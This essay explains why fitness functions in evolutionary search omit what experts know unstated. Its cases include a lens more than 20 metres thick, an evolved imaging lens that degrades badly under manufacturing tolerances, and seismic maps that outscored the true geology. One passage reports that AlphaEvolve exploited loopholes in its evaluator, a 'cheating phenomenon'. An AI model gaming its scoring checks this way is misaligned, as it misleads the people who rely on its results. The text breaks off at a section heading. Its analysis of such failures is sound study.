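# Why fitness functions omit what experts know, and the absurd solutions that result

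## Fitness functions and the knowledge experts leave unstated

An evolutionary algorithm is an automated search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them at random and retains those that score best on a formula called the fitness function. Researchers have used such algorithms to design lenses, breed simulated creatures that walk and swim, repair computer programs and infer underground rock layers from echoes. In each of these fields, somebody has written a fitness function that left out a condition too obvious to mention, and the search has returned a high-scoring solution that any specialist would reject at sight, such as an optical design that included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

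In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues suggested that experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to rule them out. The paper, which collects stories from researchers in the field, appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. How well the stories support this explanation depends on what a fitness function contains and what kind of knowledge it omits.

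### How the search works

The work begins with an encoding, a way of writing any candidate down as data. *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) described the usual form as a string of binary digits or parameters, which the program reads to build the candidate. For a legged robot, the string might set the timing and force of each leg's movements. The program generates many such strings, builds the corresponding robots in simulation and scores each one. Lehman and colleagues suggest the distance the robot walks before it falls as an intuitive fitness function for this task. The program selects survivors by score alone, keeping the robots that walked farthest. It then copies their strings, alters a few values at random, splices parts of one string into another and scores the new generation. After many rounds, the population should consist of robots that walk a long way.

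*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea of search with a small mathematical problem whose parts are easy to tell apart. The task is to draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The search space, the set of all candidates that the encoding allows, contains every way of joining the points. The objective, the general term for a scoring formula in any kind of search, is the number of lines. The ban on triangles and four-line loops is a constraint, a condition that a solution must meet whatever its score. A programmer can enforce it through a penalty, a term that worsens the score for every triangle or four-line loop.

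Many engineering problems also need a simulator, because nobody can tell from a string of numbers how far a robot will walk. The simulator computes what a candidate would do, and the objective uses that output to score the candidate. The objective, constraints, encoding and simulator together make up the specification. In a classical evolutionary algorithm, users can express what they want only through the specification.

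*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) writes the general task as minimising an objective f(x) over all x in Ω, the feasible set of candidates that meet every written equation and inequality. (Maximising a score is the same task with the sign reversed.) The paper points out that the software receives one particular description of Ω, not the mathematical problem itself. This hardly matters for the 50 points, because the puzzle is fully defined by its rules, but it does matter for a lens designer. Let A be the set of lenses that the designer would accept. If the designer leaves out a condition, called an unstated constraint, Ω contains candidates that lie outside A, and an absurd solution is one of these with a very good value of f.

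Present-day systems have changed how candidates are varied much more than how they are scored. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues tried on 67 mathematical problems, evolves computer programs by having a large language model rewrite the better ones, so the changes are informed instead of random. The user still typically supplies the evaluator, a fixed piece of code that runs each program and returns a score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which reports further experiments with AlphaEvolve, lists the test cases, the scoring, and the definition of validity (which outputs to reject as meaningless) as things this code has to settle. If an expert forgets a condition, the evaluator can accept outputs that violate it. The language model may happen to avoid such outputs, but selection still depends on the score.

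### Two kinds of implicit knowledge

Lehman and colleagues draw their conclusion from three cases: the thick lens, a set of underground maps that made no geological sense, and a carbon structure with all its atoms at one point. They write that fitness functions often lack experts' implicit knowledge, and so allow results that seem to those experts "so ridiculous, undesirable, or unexpected" that nobody thought of ruling them out or penalising them. The three cases directly show that the functions lacked a necessary condition, but it is an inference that nobody had thought of it. A designer might have considered a thickness limit and judged it unnecessary. The formula may also have come from elsewhere. The experimenters who produced the underground maps used a standard criterion from geology, and so inherited its omissions.

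Implicit knowledge is what experts know and use without stating it. They could state some of it if asked. Any optical designer can say that a lens should not be 20 metres thick, and can probably name a sensible limit. Other implicit knowledge, called tacit knowledge, is hard to put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a face, or steer a car through traffic, without being able to give the rules they follow. A geologist who sees at a glance that a map of rock layers is wrong may well be relying on tacit knowledge, and may struggle to say which measurable property of the map revealed the error.

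Le Digabel and Wild's classification of constraints shows why this difference matters in practice. They classify a constraint by whether one can measure how far a candidate meets or breaks it, whether the simulation still gives meaningful output when a candidate breaks it, whether it can be checked without running the simulation, and whether it is stated in the problem given to the solver. A written limit on lens thickness meets all four conditions, which puts it in the class they call probably the most common in classical optimization, and the easiest to handle. A geologist looking at a map can give at best a yes or a no, and only after somebody has produced the map.

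Experts could state this knowledge if asked, but someone has to think of the question first, and nobody can ask about a 20-metre lens without imagining one. An optical designer could also say whether two pieces of glass may occupy the same space, or whether the lens may be longer than the building, but might never volunteer the answers, and there is no natural end to the list of such questions.

### Three faults with similar symptoms

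When an absurd result gets a perfect score, the result alone does not show what went wrong. A constraint may be missing, the simulator may be unreliable outside its normal range, or the code may have a bug. The Lehman collection has examples of all three.

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a broken sorting program and wrote tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. The tests omitted the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, which every programmer takes for granted and could have stated at once.

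Sims encountered the second fault when he evolved swimming creatures. His simulator computed motion in small time steps by a simple method that worked well at ordinary speeds, but errors could accumulate during faster motion, which nobody had expected from the creatures. Those that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy from these errors and swam at unrealistic speeds.

Robert Feldt's 1997 attempt to evolve software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck is an excellent example of a bug, rather than of forgotten knowledge about aircraft. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number sometimes overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no force, and so no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot.

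These distinctions are not sharp. A cap on braking force would have blocked Feldt's solutions even with the bug in place. Experts also often know the range within which a simulator is reliable. Le Digabel and Wild cite a 1967 paper on condenser design in which the engineers, after evaluating a design, had to check that its Reynolds number (a quantity that characterises the flow of a fluid) was high enough to justify the equations they had used. Once somebody writes such a range into the specification, a simulator fault can be handled as an ordinary constraint.

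Optimization researchers also use the term "hidden constraint", which is easily confused with an unstated one. Le Digabel and Wild define it as a constraint not explicitly known to the solver, and list "forgotten" among its other names. It typically comes to light when the simulation crashes. If the objective uses the logarithm of x and nobody has specified that x must be positive, the first negative value produces an error. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) equates hidden constraints with faulty software; Le Digabel and Wild disagree, and use the logarithm as their counterexample. On either view, the user normally gets some signal that a calculation has failed. The 20-metre lens produced no such signal because it met the formal specification of the problem and scored well, so only a person who looked at the design could object.

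How the faults are classified also affects which cases count as evidence. Lehman and colleagues place the carbon case under "misspecified fitness functions", with the lens and the maps, and use a separate heading, "unintended debugging", for flaws in simulators and code. Yet the carbon atoms piled up because the physicists' energy model was wrong for atoms at the same point, which looks at least as much like a simulator used outside its valid range. The lens and the maps are clearer examples of omitted knowledge.

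### The collection and its limits as evidence

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in digital evolution, the study of evolutionary processes inside computers. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper, so the accounts are first-hand, and the organisers describe the collection as fact-checked. The lens and map stories also cite earlier publications that readers can check them against, but the carbon story cites none.

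Testimony of this kind can establish that a failure happens, and one well-documented lens is enough for that. It can also show how the failure happens, because contributors usually describe the fitness function, the result and the repair. It cannot show how often failures happen, because nobody counted the runs that produced sensible lenses, contributors sent in stories worth telling, and the organisers kept the best of them. Lehman and colleagues nonetheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", and that its most common source is likely a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. They are experienced practitioners and may well be right, but 32 stories chosen for being surprising cannot show how common surprises are. They leave a survey of how often researchers meet such surprises to future work, and note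 that even this would depend on self-reports.

Counting cases in journals would not settle the matter either, because such failures are rarely published. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists regard surprise as too subjective to report. The surprising result is usually irrelevant to the question under study or gets in the way of answering it. And by convention, which reviewers often enforce, authors report only the final, successful experiments. Under that convention, if a researcher gets an absurd design, adds a constraint to prevent it and publishes the design from the next run, the failure goes unrecorded.

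Readers who learn about the thick lens from a paper will probably feel that its designers should have seen it coming. Lehman and colleagues expect this reaction and attribute it to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. They ask for some leeway for the original experimenters, who they think are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems fair, but experimenters' memories are a less reliable guide to why a condition was missing. Someone looking back over several years may no longer know whether they never thought of a thickness limit or just considered it unnecessary. Lehman and colleagues add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still sometimes get comical results from a new simulation, which suggests that inexperience is not the whole explanation.

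Georgiev and colleagues provide some corroboration from outside the collection. They set out to do mathematics, not to gather odd stories, but they too report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up. Some loopholes arose when the mathematicians took a condition that must hold everywhere, such as that a function be positive, and checked it only at separate points. They knew the full condition and had tried to enforce it, but their check was weaker. The episode therefore confirms that a search will use a gap in its specification, but it gives little evidence that experts forget to state what they know. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did much better whenever its user was an expert in the problem, and that a perceptive hint from an expert, written into the prompt, nearly always improved the results considerably. This finding is closer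 to the claim of Lehman and colleagues.

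## Evolved lenses that met the specification and could not be used

A group at Université Laval in Quebec produced the lens more than 20 metres thick while trying to automate lens design in the early 2000s. The group described its work in a conference paper, a doctoral thesis, an analysis written with a professional optical designer, and a prize entry. These documents confirm the thickness of the lens but contradict another part of the published anecdote. They also describe a second evolved lens, of ordinary size, that lost its advantage once the group allowed for manufacturing errors.

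### What a merit function measures

An ideal lens would bring all the light from one point of a scene to one point of the image, but a real lens spreads it over a small patch. Designers judge a lens largely by the size of that patch. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) explains how design software calculates that size.

The software follows individual rays through the lens. Wherever a ray passes from air into glass or back, it bends according to Snell's law:

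n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the refractive indices of the two materials, which measure how strongly each slows light, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface. For rays close to the axis of the lens, the angles are small, sin θ almost equals θ, and the law reduces to n₁θ₁ ≈ n₂θ₂. Under this approximation, all the rays that arrive at the same angle meet at a single point. Rays traced with the exact law land slightly elsewhere, and opticians call these discrepancies aberrations. Spherical aberration blurs the image because rays through the edge of a lens focus at a different distance from rays through its centre. Distortion leaves points sharp but shifts them, so that the sides of a square curve outward or inward.

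To measure the blur, the software traces many parallel rays that enter at a chosen angle, records where each one strikes the image plane, and computes the spread of those positions, called the RMS (root mean square, a kind of average) blur spot. A merit function combines such measurements into one score. Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, describe it as a measure of how far a design departs from the ideal required performance, so lower values are better. It covers price, weight or ease of manufacture only if somebody adds terms for them.

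### How designers supply the rest

A designer can often do without such terms because the designer chooses the number and rough shapes of the lenses at the start, and an optimisation program then makes only small changes. The program adjusts the curvatures, thicknesses and spacings, and accepts changes that lower the merit function. Forbes and Jones, in *Global Optimization In Lens Design*, compare this to rolling down a hillside until no more rolling is possible. The program stops at a local minimum, a design that no small change can improve. Kidger (1987), in *The 'Local Minimum' Problem*, observed that this is usually not the best design available, and that designers have to look for alternatives "more or less empirically".

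The result therefore depends heavily on the starting design. Forbes and Jones conclude that conventional computer-aided design mainly refines the designer's original system. If that system resembles a lens somebody has already built, the refined version will probably have sensible dimensions too, even if the merit function doesn't include them.

Designers apply their knowledge again at the end. Thibault and colleagues explain that the design with the lowest merit function is not always the best, because of cost and fabrication, so a designer picks one or two promising candidates and refines them. The final choice depends on likely cost, manufacturing, assembly, procurement and what they call "personal feeling". An experienced designer also knows when to steer the program in a more fruitful direction during the optimisation.

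A designer who works this way has little reason to write a size limit into the merit function. A lens 20 metres thick is very far from any familiar starting form, and the designer would reject it if it appeared. Omitting the limit is reasonable as long as a person chooses the starting form and checks the result.

Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues at Laval (2007) wrote in *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* that their method simulates the modern design process by replacing human experts with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm begins from random lenses, so it does not use a designer's sense of what makes a good starting or finished design. Other researchers had seen a need to write some of that knowledge into their programs. In *Global view of optical design space*, Sturlesi and O'Shea (1991) used a simple expert system, a program built on specialists' rules,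 to exclude unfavourable regions from an automated search.

### The monochromatic quartet

For its first test, the group took a problem from the friendly competition at the 1990 International Lens Design Conference. That year's organiser, Donald O'Shea, called the problem the monochromatic quartet. Entrants had to design a lens from four elements (single pieces of glass), all of an ordinary type called BK7. The focal length was 100 mm and the aperture f/3, so the focal length was three times the diameter of the incoming beam. The lens had to form a flat image of very distant objects up to 15 degrees off its axis, in light of a single wavelength. The merit function was the average RMS blur spot at 0, 10.5 and 15 degrees.

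The rules, which Beaulieu and colleagues reproduce, were written with some care to avoid loopholes. They allowed only spherical surfaces, required at least 2 mm of glass in each element and kept distortion below 1%. They also banned vignetting, the loss of light towards the edge of the image. The stated reason was that an entrant might otherwise improve the score at the edge by blocking some of the rays there. The rules set "no upper limit on the size of the lens".

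According to *MQUARTET.LEN*, a page by Lambda Research, which makes the OSLO design program, entrants submitted 44 designs and the top five were essentially the same. Beaulieu and colleagues add that the best 11 fell into only two families. The organisers at first took this agreement as a sign that the contest had found the best possible lenses.

The winning lens was already strange. Gagné's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmes évolutionnaires appliqués à la reconnaissance des formes et à la conception* (2005), gives its dimensions. For a focal length of 100 mm, it measures about 36 cm from the first surface to the image, and one of its four elements is a block of glass 23 cm thick. Expert designers do not normally propose such lenses to clients. In *Monochromatic quartet explained*, Williamson (1992) traced one solution to the contest back to several photographic and microlithographic lenses (the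 latter print circuit patterns on silicon), which illustrates how much a starting form can contribute. He did not claim that the solution was practical, and pointed out that "the problem did not require it to be so". He also tried breaking the rule against mirrors, found a significantly better design, and concluded that even a global optimum is only the best within a given set of constraints.

So the human entrants exploited the missing size limit too, and at least one of them did so knowingly.

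### The lens 20 metres thick

In their first search, in 2002, Beaulieu and colleagues encoded each lens as a string of binary digits that limited every thickness to 2–250 mm and every gap to 0–250 mm. They described these bounds as wide enough to include all physically feasible solutions. Their best lens was about 59 cm long.

For the work in his thesis, Gagné changed the algorithm and the encoding. He used an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm that works directly on real numbers and adjusts the size of its random changes as it goes. Fifteen numbers described each lens: seven curvatures, four thicknesses, three gaps and the position of the stop, the opening that limits the beam. The program calculated the remaining quantities so that each candidate had the right focal length and aperture. It obtained each thickness in millimetres from an evolved number x by the formula

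thickness = |10x| + 2

The formula guarantees the 2 mm minimum in the contest rules. It sets no maximum, because x can grow without limit. In the first generation x lay between −1 and 1, so no element began thicker than 12 mm.

Lower scores were better. A lens that broke a rule, for instance by vignetting or excessive distortion, scored 1,000 plus its aberrations and a set of penalties. A lens that obeyed the rules scored its average blur spot, which for a good design is a few thousandths of a millimetre, so any legal lens of reasonable quality beat every illegal one. Gagné's program then passed each legal lens to CODE V, a commercial design package, for six seconds of local optimisation, and rescored it if it still obeyed the rules. Each run evolved five populations of 50 lenses for 250 generations and took about a week on a desktop computer.

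The best lens had a blur spot of 0.00167 mm, 23% smaller than the 0.00218 mm that Gagné measured for the winning contest entry. The first element of this evolved lens was 20.3 metres thick and more than 18 metres across. The second was 2.4 metres thick, and the third a little over 4 mm. All five independent runs converged on the same family of designs, so the result did not depend on one random start.

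The table compares it with three other designs for the same problem. Each length is the sum of the published thicknesses and gaps, up to the image.

| Design | Average blur spot | Length | Thickest element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning contest entry, 1990 | 0.00218 mm | 36 cm | 23 cm |
| Evolved lens, no upper limit (Gagné) | 0.00167 mm | 23.3 m | 20.3 m |
| Evolved lens, no upper limit, second algorithm (Gagné) | 0.00393 mm | 20 cm | 8 cm |
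| Evolved lens, 25 cm limit, after a further round of evolution (Beaulieu and colleagues) | 0.0016 mm | 59 cm | 17 cm |

Gagné called the giant lens "assez excentrique" (rather eccentric) but noted that it met every specification of the problem. He supposed that human designers avoid such lenses for obvious practical reasons.

It is harder to say that anyone had forgotten those reasons, because the contest rules mentioned size and expressly left it free, and the Laval group had used a limit of its own three years before. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that nobody had thought of excluding such a lens. Gagné does not explain why the limit disappeared, but the change of encoding may be the reason. A fixed string of binary digits can represent only a fixed range of values, so in 2002 somebody had to choose a maximum thickness, and chose a sensible one. The real-number encoding did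 not require that choice. If this is right, the limit was a by-product of the data format and was lost when the format changed. The group may still have been surprised by the size of the resulting lens. In that case they misjudged the effect of a freedom the rules gave them, which is slightly different from never having thought about size.

A generous cap on thickness seems unlikely to have reduced image quality much, since the 59 cm lens scored about as well as the 23-metre one. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different programs, and Beaulieu and colleagues warn that blur spots this small are sensitive to rounding errors and to the exact placement of the image plane.

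The second algorithm in the table, CMA-ES, is another evolution strategy, and Gagné ran it with the same encoding. It needed less than a tenth of the computing time and returned a lens of normal proportions, which belonged to one of the two contest families and scored 57% worse than the best human design in that family. Leaving a limit unwritten therefore does not always produce an absurd result. Here the faster search stopped at a familiar type of design and the more thorough one went beyond it, a pattern that has a general explanation in the theory of search. Engineers still use CMA-ES on lenses. *Constrained optimization of a zoom lens with CMA-ES algorithm* (2025), from the defence company Thales and the French research institute Inria, uses it instead of the usual gradient-based methods.

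The contest's merit function left out size, and it also sampled the blur at only three angles, although a real user would care about all the angles in between. Thibault and colleagues plotted the blur across the whole field for the winning contest entry and the CMA-ES lens, and it was more uniform in the human design.

### How far the anecdote holds up

The thickness is correct. The thesis lists the first element as 20,297 mm thick, and in the group's slides for a 2007 prize competition, Gagné and colleagues label the drawing "23 meters long!"

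Lehman and colleagues wrote that the evolved lens outperformed the earlier solutions "by a factor of two", but both the thesis and the slides put the improvement at 23%. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Gagné and colleagues in *Applied Soft Computing*. The group's prize entry describes a report then under review at that journal as partly based on the lens chapter of the thesis. The article could contain a later and better run, but the slides date from July 2007 and still give 23%, so an error in the anecdote is much more likely.

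The factor of two may have come from a different lens. In 2005, Thibault and colleagues called the evolved solutions to the quartet "slightly better" than those presented at the competition, and gave a factor of "almost two" for the imaging lens they studied next. They included a drawing of the giant lens but never mentioned its size or anything else odd about it.

Lehman and colleagues also attribute the earlier solutions to a paper that used a non-evolutionary optimisation algorithm. Those solutions were competition entries by human designers using ordinary design software. These small errors do not change the point of the story. But all four members of the lens group were co-authors of the collection, so a wrong number got past both first-hand contributors and a fact-checking process. The other anecdotes deserve caution where no earlier publication is available to check them against.

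### An imaging lens that was hard to build

The giant lens was a solution to an artificial problem, but the group's second problem came from a paying client, who had commissioned an imaging lens from the Institut national d'optique (INO), an optics research centre in Quebec. INO's designers had a budget of about 40 hours, and Thibault and colleagues have no doubt that the designers could have done better with more time.

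The client's specification allowed the lens up to five elements, each less than 30 mm in diameter. The distance from object to image had to be between 110 and 130 mm, and the distance from the lens to the detector had to be less than 44 mm. For image quality, at least 75% of the light from a point had to fall within a circle 0.015 mm across, the size of one detector cell.

Gagné evolved 30 numbers per lens, including the optical properties of each glass. He turned the size limits into penalties, which ruled out a lens the size of a building. He also confined the glass properties to a region that contained the most common glasses, so the search could not produce a lens that needed an exotic material.

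The evolved lens was far better than INO's by the client's measure. Gagné reports that its 75% circle was at most 11.68 micrometres across anywhere in the image, compared with 33.3 for the INO design. The INO design met the 15-micrometre target only near the centre. Evolution produced good scores reliably, with the best lenses of the five runs averaging 12.19 micrometres.

An optical designer would have hesitated over the shapes in the evolved lens. Thibault and colleagues describe the INO lens as bending the rays quite smoothly, with elements whose shapes a manufacturer would accept. In the evolved lens the rays turned more sharply, especially at the last element, and the second element was a concentric lens, a curved shell whose two faces share nearly the same centre. Gagné called this shell thin and fragile and expected trouble in assembly. He wrote that a human designer naturally takes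 such things into account, while the algorithm does so only if somebody configures it to. He did not blame the algorithm, since nobody had clearly stated such a requirement. His remedy was to build some common sense about optical design into the search as a set of general constraints.

The published dimensions suggest one rule that the experts may have followed although it was not in the specification. No element in the INO lens is thinner than 2 mm, and three of the five are within a few thousandths of a millimetre of that figure, which looks very much like a minimum set in the design program. The quartet rules had stated such a minimum, but the specification for the imaging lens did not. Gagné's encoding again started every element at 2 mm or more, but the local optimiser could evidently go lower, since the shell in his best lens is 0.52 mm thick.

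### What manufacturing errors did to the two designs

Thibault and colleagues then examined how the two lenses would survive manufacture. Every real element comes out slightly too thick or thin and sits slightly off-centre, and a designer estimates the effect by tolerancing: choosing the largest errors that the workshop may make and calculating how much each would enlarge the spot. They used these limits for both lenses:

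| Property | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| Refractive index of the glass | ±0.001 |
| Abbe number (how much the glass separates colours) | ±1.0 |
| Thickness of an element at its centre | ±0.1 mm |
| Thickness of an air gap | ±0.1 mm |
| Wedge (one edge of an element thicker than the other) | ±0.05 mm |
| Element off-centre | ±0.1 mm |
| Surface shape (power and irregularity) | 4 fringes and 1 fringe |

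A fringe is a unit of surface error that opticians read from an interference pattern. The analysis also allowed for refocusing after assembly by changing the distance to the detector within a range of 5 mm.

They first introduced one error at a time. The most damaging error in the INO lens was a shift of the third element off-centre, which changed the RMS spot size by 109%. In the evolved lens, it was an error in the thickness of the concentric shell, which changed the spot size by 1500%.

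Next they simulated 20 complete builds of each design. For each build, they drew all the errors at random from normal distributions, so that errors could add up or partly cancel as they would in a workshop.

| Result of 20 simulated builds | INO lens | Evolved lens |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest increase in spot size | 158% | 225% |
| Average increase | 300% | 850% |
| Largest increase | 500% | 1900% |
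| Spot size achieved with 90% probability | under 32 micrometres | under 63 micrometres |
| Spot size achieved with 50% probability | under 25 micrometres | under 34 micrometres |
| Spot size achieved with 10% probability | under 13 micrometres | under 15 micrometres |

On paper, the evolved lens's spot was about half the size of the INO lens's. (The thesis figures give a ratio closer to three, because they compare the worst 75% circles instead of RMS spots.) Across builds, the INO lens's spot grew by an average of 300%, to four times its original size, while the evolved lens's grew by 850%, to nine and a half times. This left the evolved lens slightly worse on average. Its bad builds were much worse, and a manufacturer has to plan for those.

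The thin shell probably accounts for a good part of this. An error of 0.1 mm is 5% of the thickness of a 2 mm element, but 19% of the thickness of a 0.52 mm one. The merit function scored every lens as if the workshop would make it perfectly, so it did not penalize designs that depended on near-perfect thickness.

With only 20 builds in each set, the 90% figures depend on the two or three worst, and each set has a 12% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times) of containing no build that exceeds the true 90% value. Repeating the simulation could easily change the 63 or the 32 by a fair amount, so Thibault and colleagues' claim that the human design would give a spot "twice as small" is only approximate. The direction of the result is much more certain. The average increase for the evolved lens was larger than the worst increase among the 20 builds of the INO lens, and the gap between 109%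 and 1500% comes from calculating the effects of single errors, which involves no sampling. Tighter tolerances would help the evolved lens but raise its price. The comparison covers one pair of designs for one client, so it cannot establish that evolved lenses in general are more fragile than human designs.

Thibault and colleagues were not very surprised by the outcome. Sensitivity to errors depends on the overall shape of the elements and on how sharply they bend the light, and designers use their experience to discard bad shapes during optimisation. They describe shape as "somewhat difficult to put into numbers" and closer to the designer's personal feeling. This is tacit knowledge, but the same paper had already measured the effect of a bad shape with the tolerancing tools of Zemax, a commercial design program. A designer who cannot write a formula for a good shape may still be able to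 have the computer calculate how much manufacturing and assembly errors would degrade a lens with a bad one. Thibault and colleagues therefore proposed adding manufacturing and assembly tolerances to the search as another objective.

They based their confidence on an earlier experiment in which the group had evolved the imaging lens for cost as well as image quality. Gagné reports that this search produced a range of compromises. One had a 75% circle of 28.4 micrometres, better than the INO lens, at an estimated 32% less cost. The design he chose as the best overall met the 15-micrometre target everywhere but cost more than four times as much as INO's. His cost estimate was based on the price of glass per gram and left out the labour of grinding or mounting an element. The chosen lens had an element 0.44 mm thick, even thinner than the shell that had caused the trouble before.

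## Underground maps that fitted the seismic data and made no geological sense

A workshop could have built the evolved imaging lens, whatever its quality, but a map of underground rock can be wrong, because the rock already exists. In the late 1990s Marc Schoenauer, a French specialist in evolutionary algorithms, worked with colleagues at the University of Pau and the French Petroleum Institute (IFP) on inferring such maps from seismic echoes. Their algorithm returned maps that no geologist would have believed, and some of them scored better than the correct map.

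The task is an inverse problem, in which hidden causes are inferred from measured effects. *Non-parametric identification of geological models* (Schoenauer, Ehinger and Braunschweig, 1998) describes it as a search for a geological model γ* such that φ(γ*) = R*. R* is the recorded result, and φ is the calculation that predicts what a survey would record over a given model. φ is known from physics, but more than one model may give R*.

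### From echoes to a map

Singh (2006) points out in *Application des algorithmes évolutionnaires à la détermination de modèles de vitesse* that oil has no physical property that would reveal it from a distance. Exploration companies therefore look for rock structures that could trap it. To find them, a survey crew sets off an explosion near the surface. Sound waves travel down, and some of their energy bounces back wherever one kind of rock meets another. Receivers on the surface record the pressure over time, and each recording is called a seismogram.

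To convert an echo's arrival time into a depth, geophysicists need to know how fast sound travels through the rock. The speed ranges from 1,500 metres per second in water to 6,000 or more in compact sedimentary rock. They therefore need a map of wave speeds, and a wrong map badly distorts their picture of the structures. Singh mentions the enormous cost of wells drilled into structures that were not there.

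Suppose that a single receiver stands next to the explosion and records echoes after one second and after two. A wave takes 2h/v seconds to go down and up through a layer of thickness h in which sound travels at speed v. At least two maps explain the recording:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper layer | 1,000 m at 2,000 m/s | 1,250 m at 2,500 m/s |
| Time down and up through it | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
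| Lower layer | 1,500 m at 3,000 m/s | 2,000 m at 4,000 m/s |
| Time down and up through it | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Depth of the second boundary | 2,500 m | 3,250 m |

Both maps predict the two echoes exactly, but they place the second boundary at depths 750 metres apart. Any other pair of layers with the same ratios of thickness to speed would fit just as well, so mathematicians call the problem non-unique.

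### What the standard criterion computes

Survey crews reduce the ambiguity by placing receivers at many distances from the explosion. If the explosion and the receiver are 2H apart, an echo from a flat boundary at depth Z below a single uniform layer takes

T = 2√(H² + Z²) / v

With a receiver 2,000 metres away, the first echo takes 1.41 seconds on map A and 1.28 seconds on map B, so this one extra recording is enough to tell the two upper layers apart.

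In practice, geophysicists use a procedure called migration, which runs the calculation backwards. They assume a map of speeds, and the program moves every recorded echo to the depth it would have come from. Suppose map A is correct. If the program assumes 2,000 m/s, it places the first boundary at 1,000 metres for both receivers. If it assumes 2,500 m/s, it places the boundary at 1,250 metres for the near receiver and 1,458 for the far one. There is only one boundary, so the assumed speed must be wrong. TU Delft's *Automatic velocity analysis* states the general principle that recordings made at different distances should provide the same image of the subsurface.

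To check this, geophysicists line up the images from different distances side by side. A boundary then appears as a flat line if the speeds are right and as a curve if they are wrong. The score for flatness is called semblance. Singh writes it with integrals, but sums show the idea more easily. For one position on the surface,

S = Σ_z (Σ_h I(z,h))² / Σ_z Σ_h I(z,h)²

where I(z,h) is the strength of the image at depth z obtained from distance h. The program adds up S over all positions. Take three images that each contain one pulse of height 1. If all three pulses lie at the same depth, the top of the fraction is (1 + 1 + 1)² = 9, the bottom is 3, and S = 3. If they lie at three different depths, the top is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and S = 1.

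Semblance works very well in simple conditions. Singh shows that for one flat boundary under uniform rock, it peaks sharply at the true speed. But the speeds enter the formula only indirectly, through the positions where migration puts the echoes, so semblance does not reward geologically plausible maps or penalize ridiculous ones. And although correct speeds make the lines flat, it does not follow that flat lines come only from correct speeds.

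### Maps that scored better than the truth

Earlier evolutionary searches had kept the maps simple. *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* (Schoenauer and Sebag, 2002) explains that they either fixed the layout of the rock blocks in advance and searched only for the speeds, or described the speeds by splines, smooth curves controlled by a limited set of numbers. Schoenauer's group wanted an encoding that did not presuppose the answer. Each of its candidates was a list of points with assigned speeds. Every place underground took the speed of the nearest point, which divided the map into polyhedral blocks known as Voronoi cells. To combine two maps, the program drew a random line across both and exchanged the points on one side. It also shifted points, changed their speeds, and added or deleted points, so the number of blocks could evolve too. According to Singh, a few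 dozen points can replace a grid of 200 by 200 squares, which would need 40,000 separate speeds.

The group tried two fitness functions. The first simulated the whole survey for each candidate map and added up the squared differences between the simulated and recorded seismograms. This least-squares approach was well established. *Two-dimensional nonlinear inversion of seismic waveforms* (Gauthier, Virieux and Tarantola, 1986) had already set it up for problems with 10,000 to a million unknowns, although it improved a single map step by step instead of evolving a population. Least squares worked for Schoenauer's group on coarse grids in 1998, but the simulations took far too much computing time at realistic resolution. The second function, semblance, needed about a tenth of the computing time, and the geophysicists on the project also considered it more robust. The group therefore chose semblance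 for its first experiments on Picrocol, a realistic artificial model of the underground built at IFP.

Schoenauer and Sebag call the results "disastrous". Some totally unrealistic maps had better semblance than the correct one. Their example is a layer of very slow rock sandwiched between two layers of very fast rock. Even beginning geophysics students, they write, would have rejected such maps, but the formulation of the problem offered no way to include that common sense.

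*Evolutionary Algorithms as fitness function debuggers* (Mansanné, Carrère and colleagues, 1999), the first published account, calls the solutions "obviously physically absurd" in its abstract and adds that they fulfilled the geophysical criterion almost perfectly. Lehman and colleagues quote its statement that nobody "having even the smallest experience in seismic data" could take the maps for a solution, and they describe chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks. The fault lay in which speeds ended up next to each other, not in the polyhedra, since every map this encoding could produce was made of them, including the good ones.

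Lehman and colleagues describe the data as echoes of controlled explosions, but Schoenauer and Sebag report that the seismograms were simulated from a known artificial map. This makes the case stronger, because the group knew the right answer. With field recordings, someone could have argued that the strange map was right and the expert was wrong, and only drilling would have settled it. A more thorough search would not have helped, because the right map did not have the highest score. The failure did not occur every time. Singh, whose thesis Schoenauer supervised, writes that the optimised maps were geologically meaningless at times, and reproduces one with beautifully flat lines.

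### How a sandwich of rock can line up the echoes

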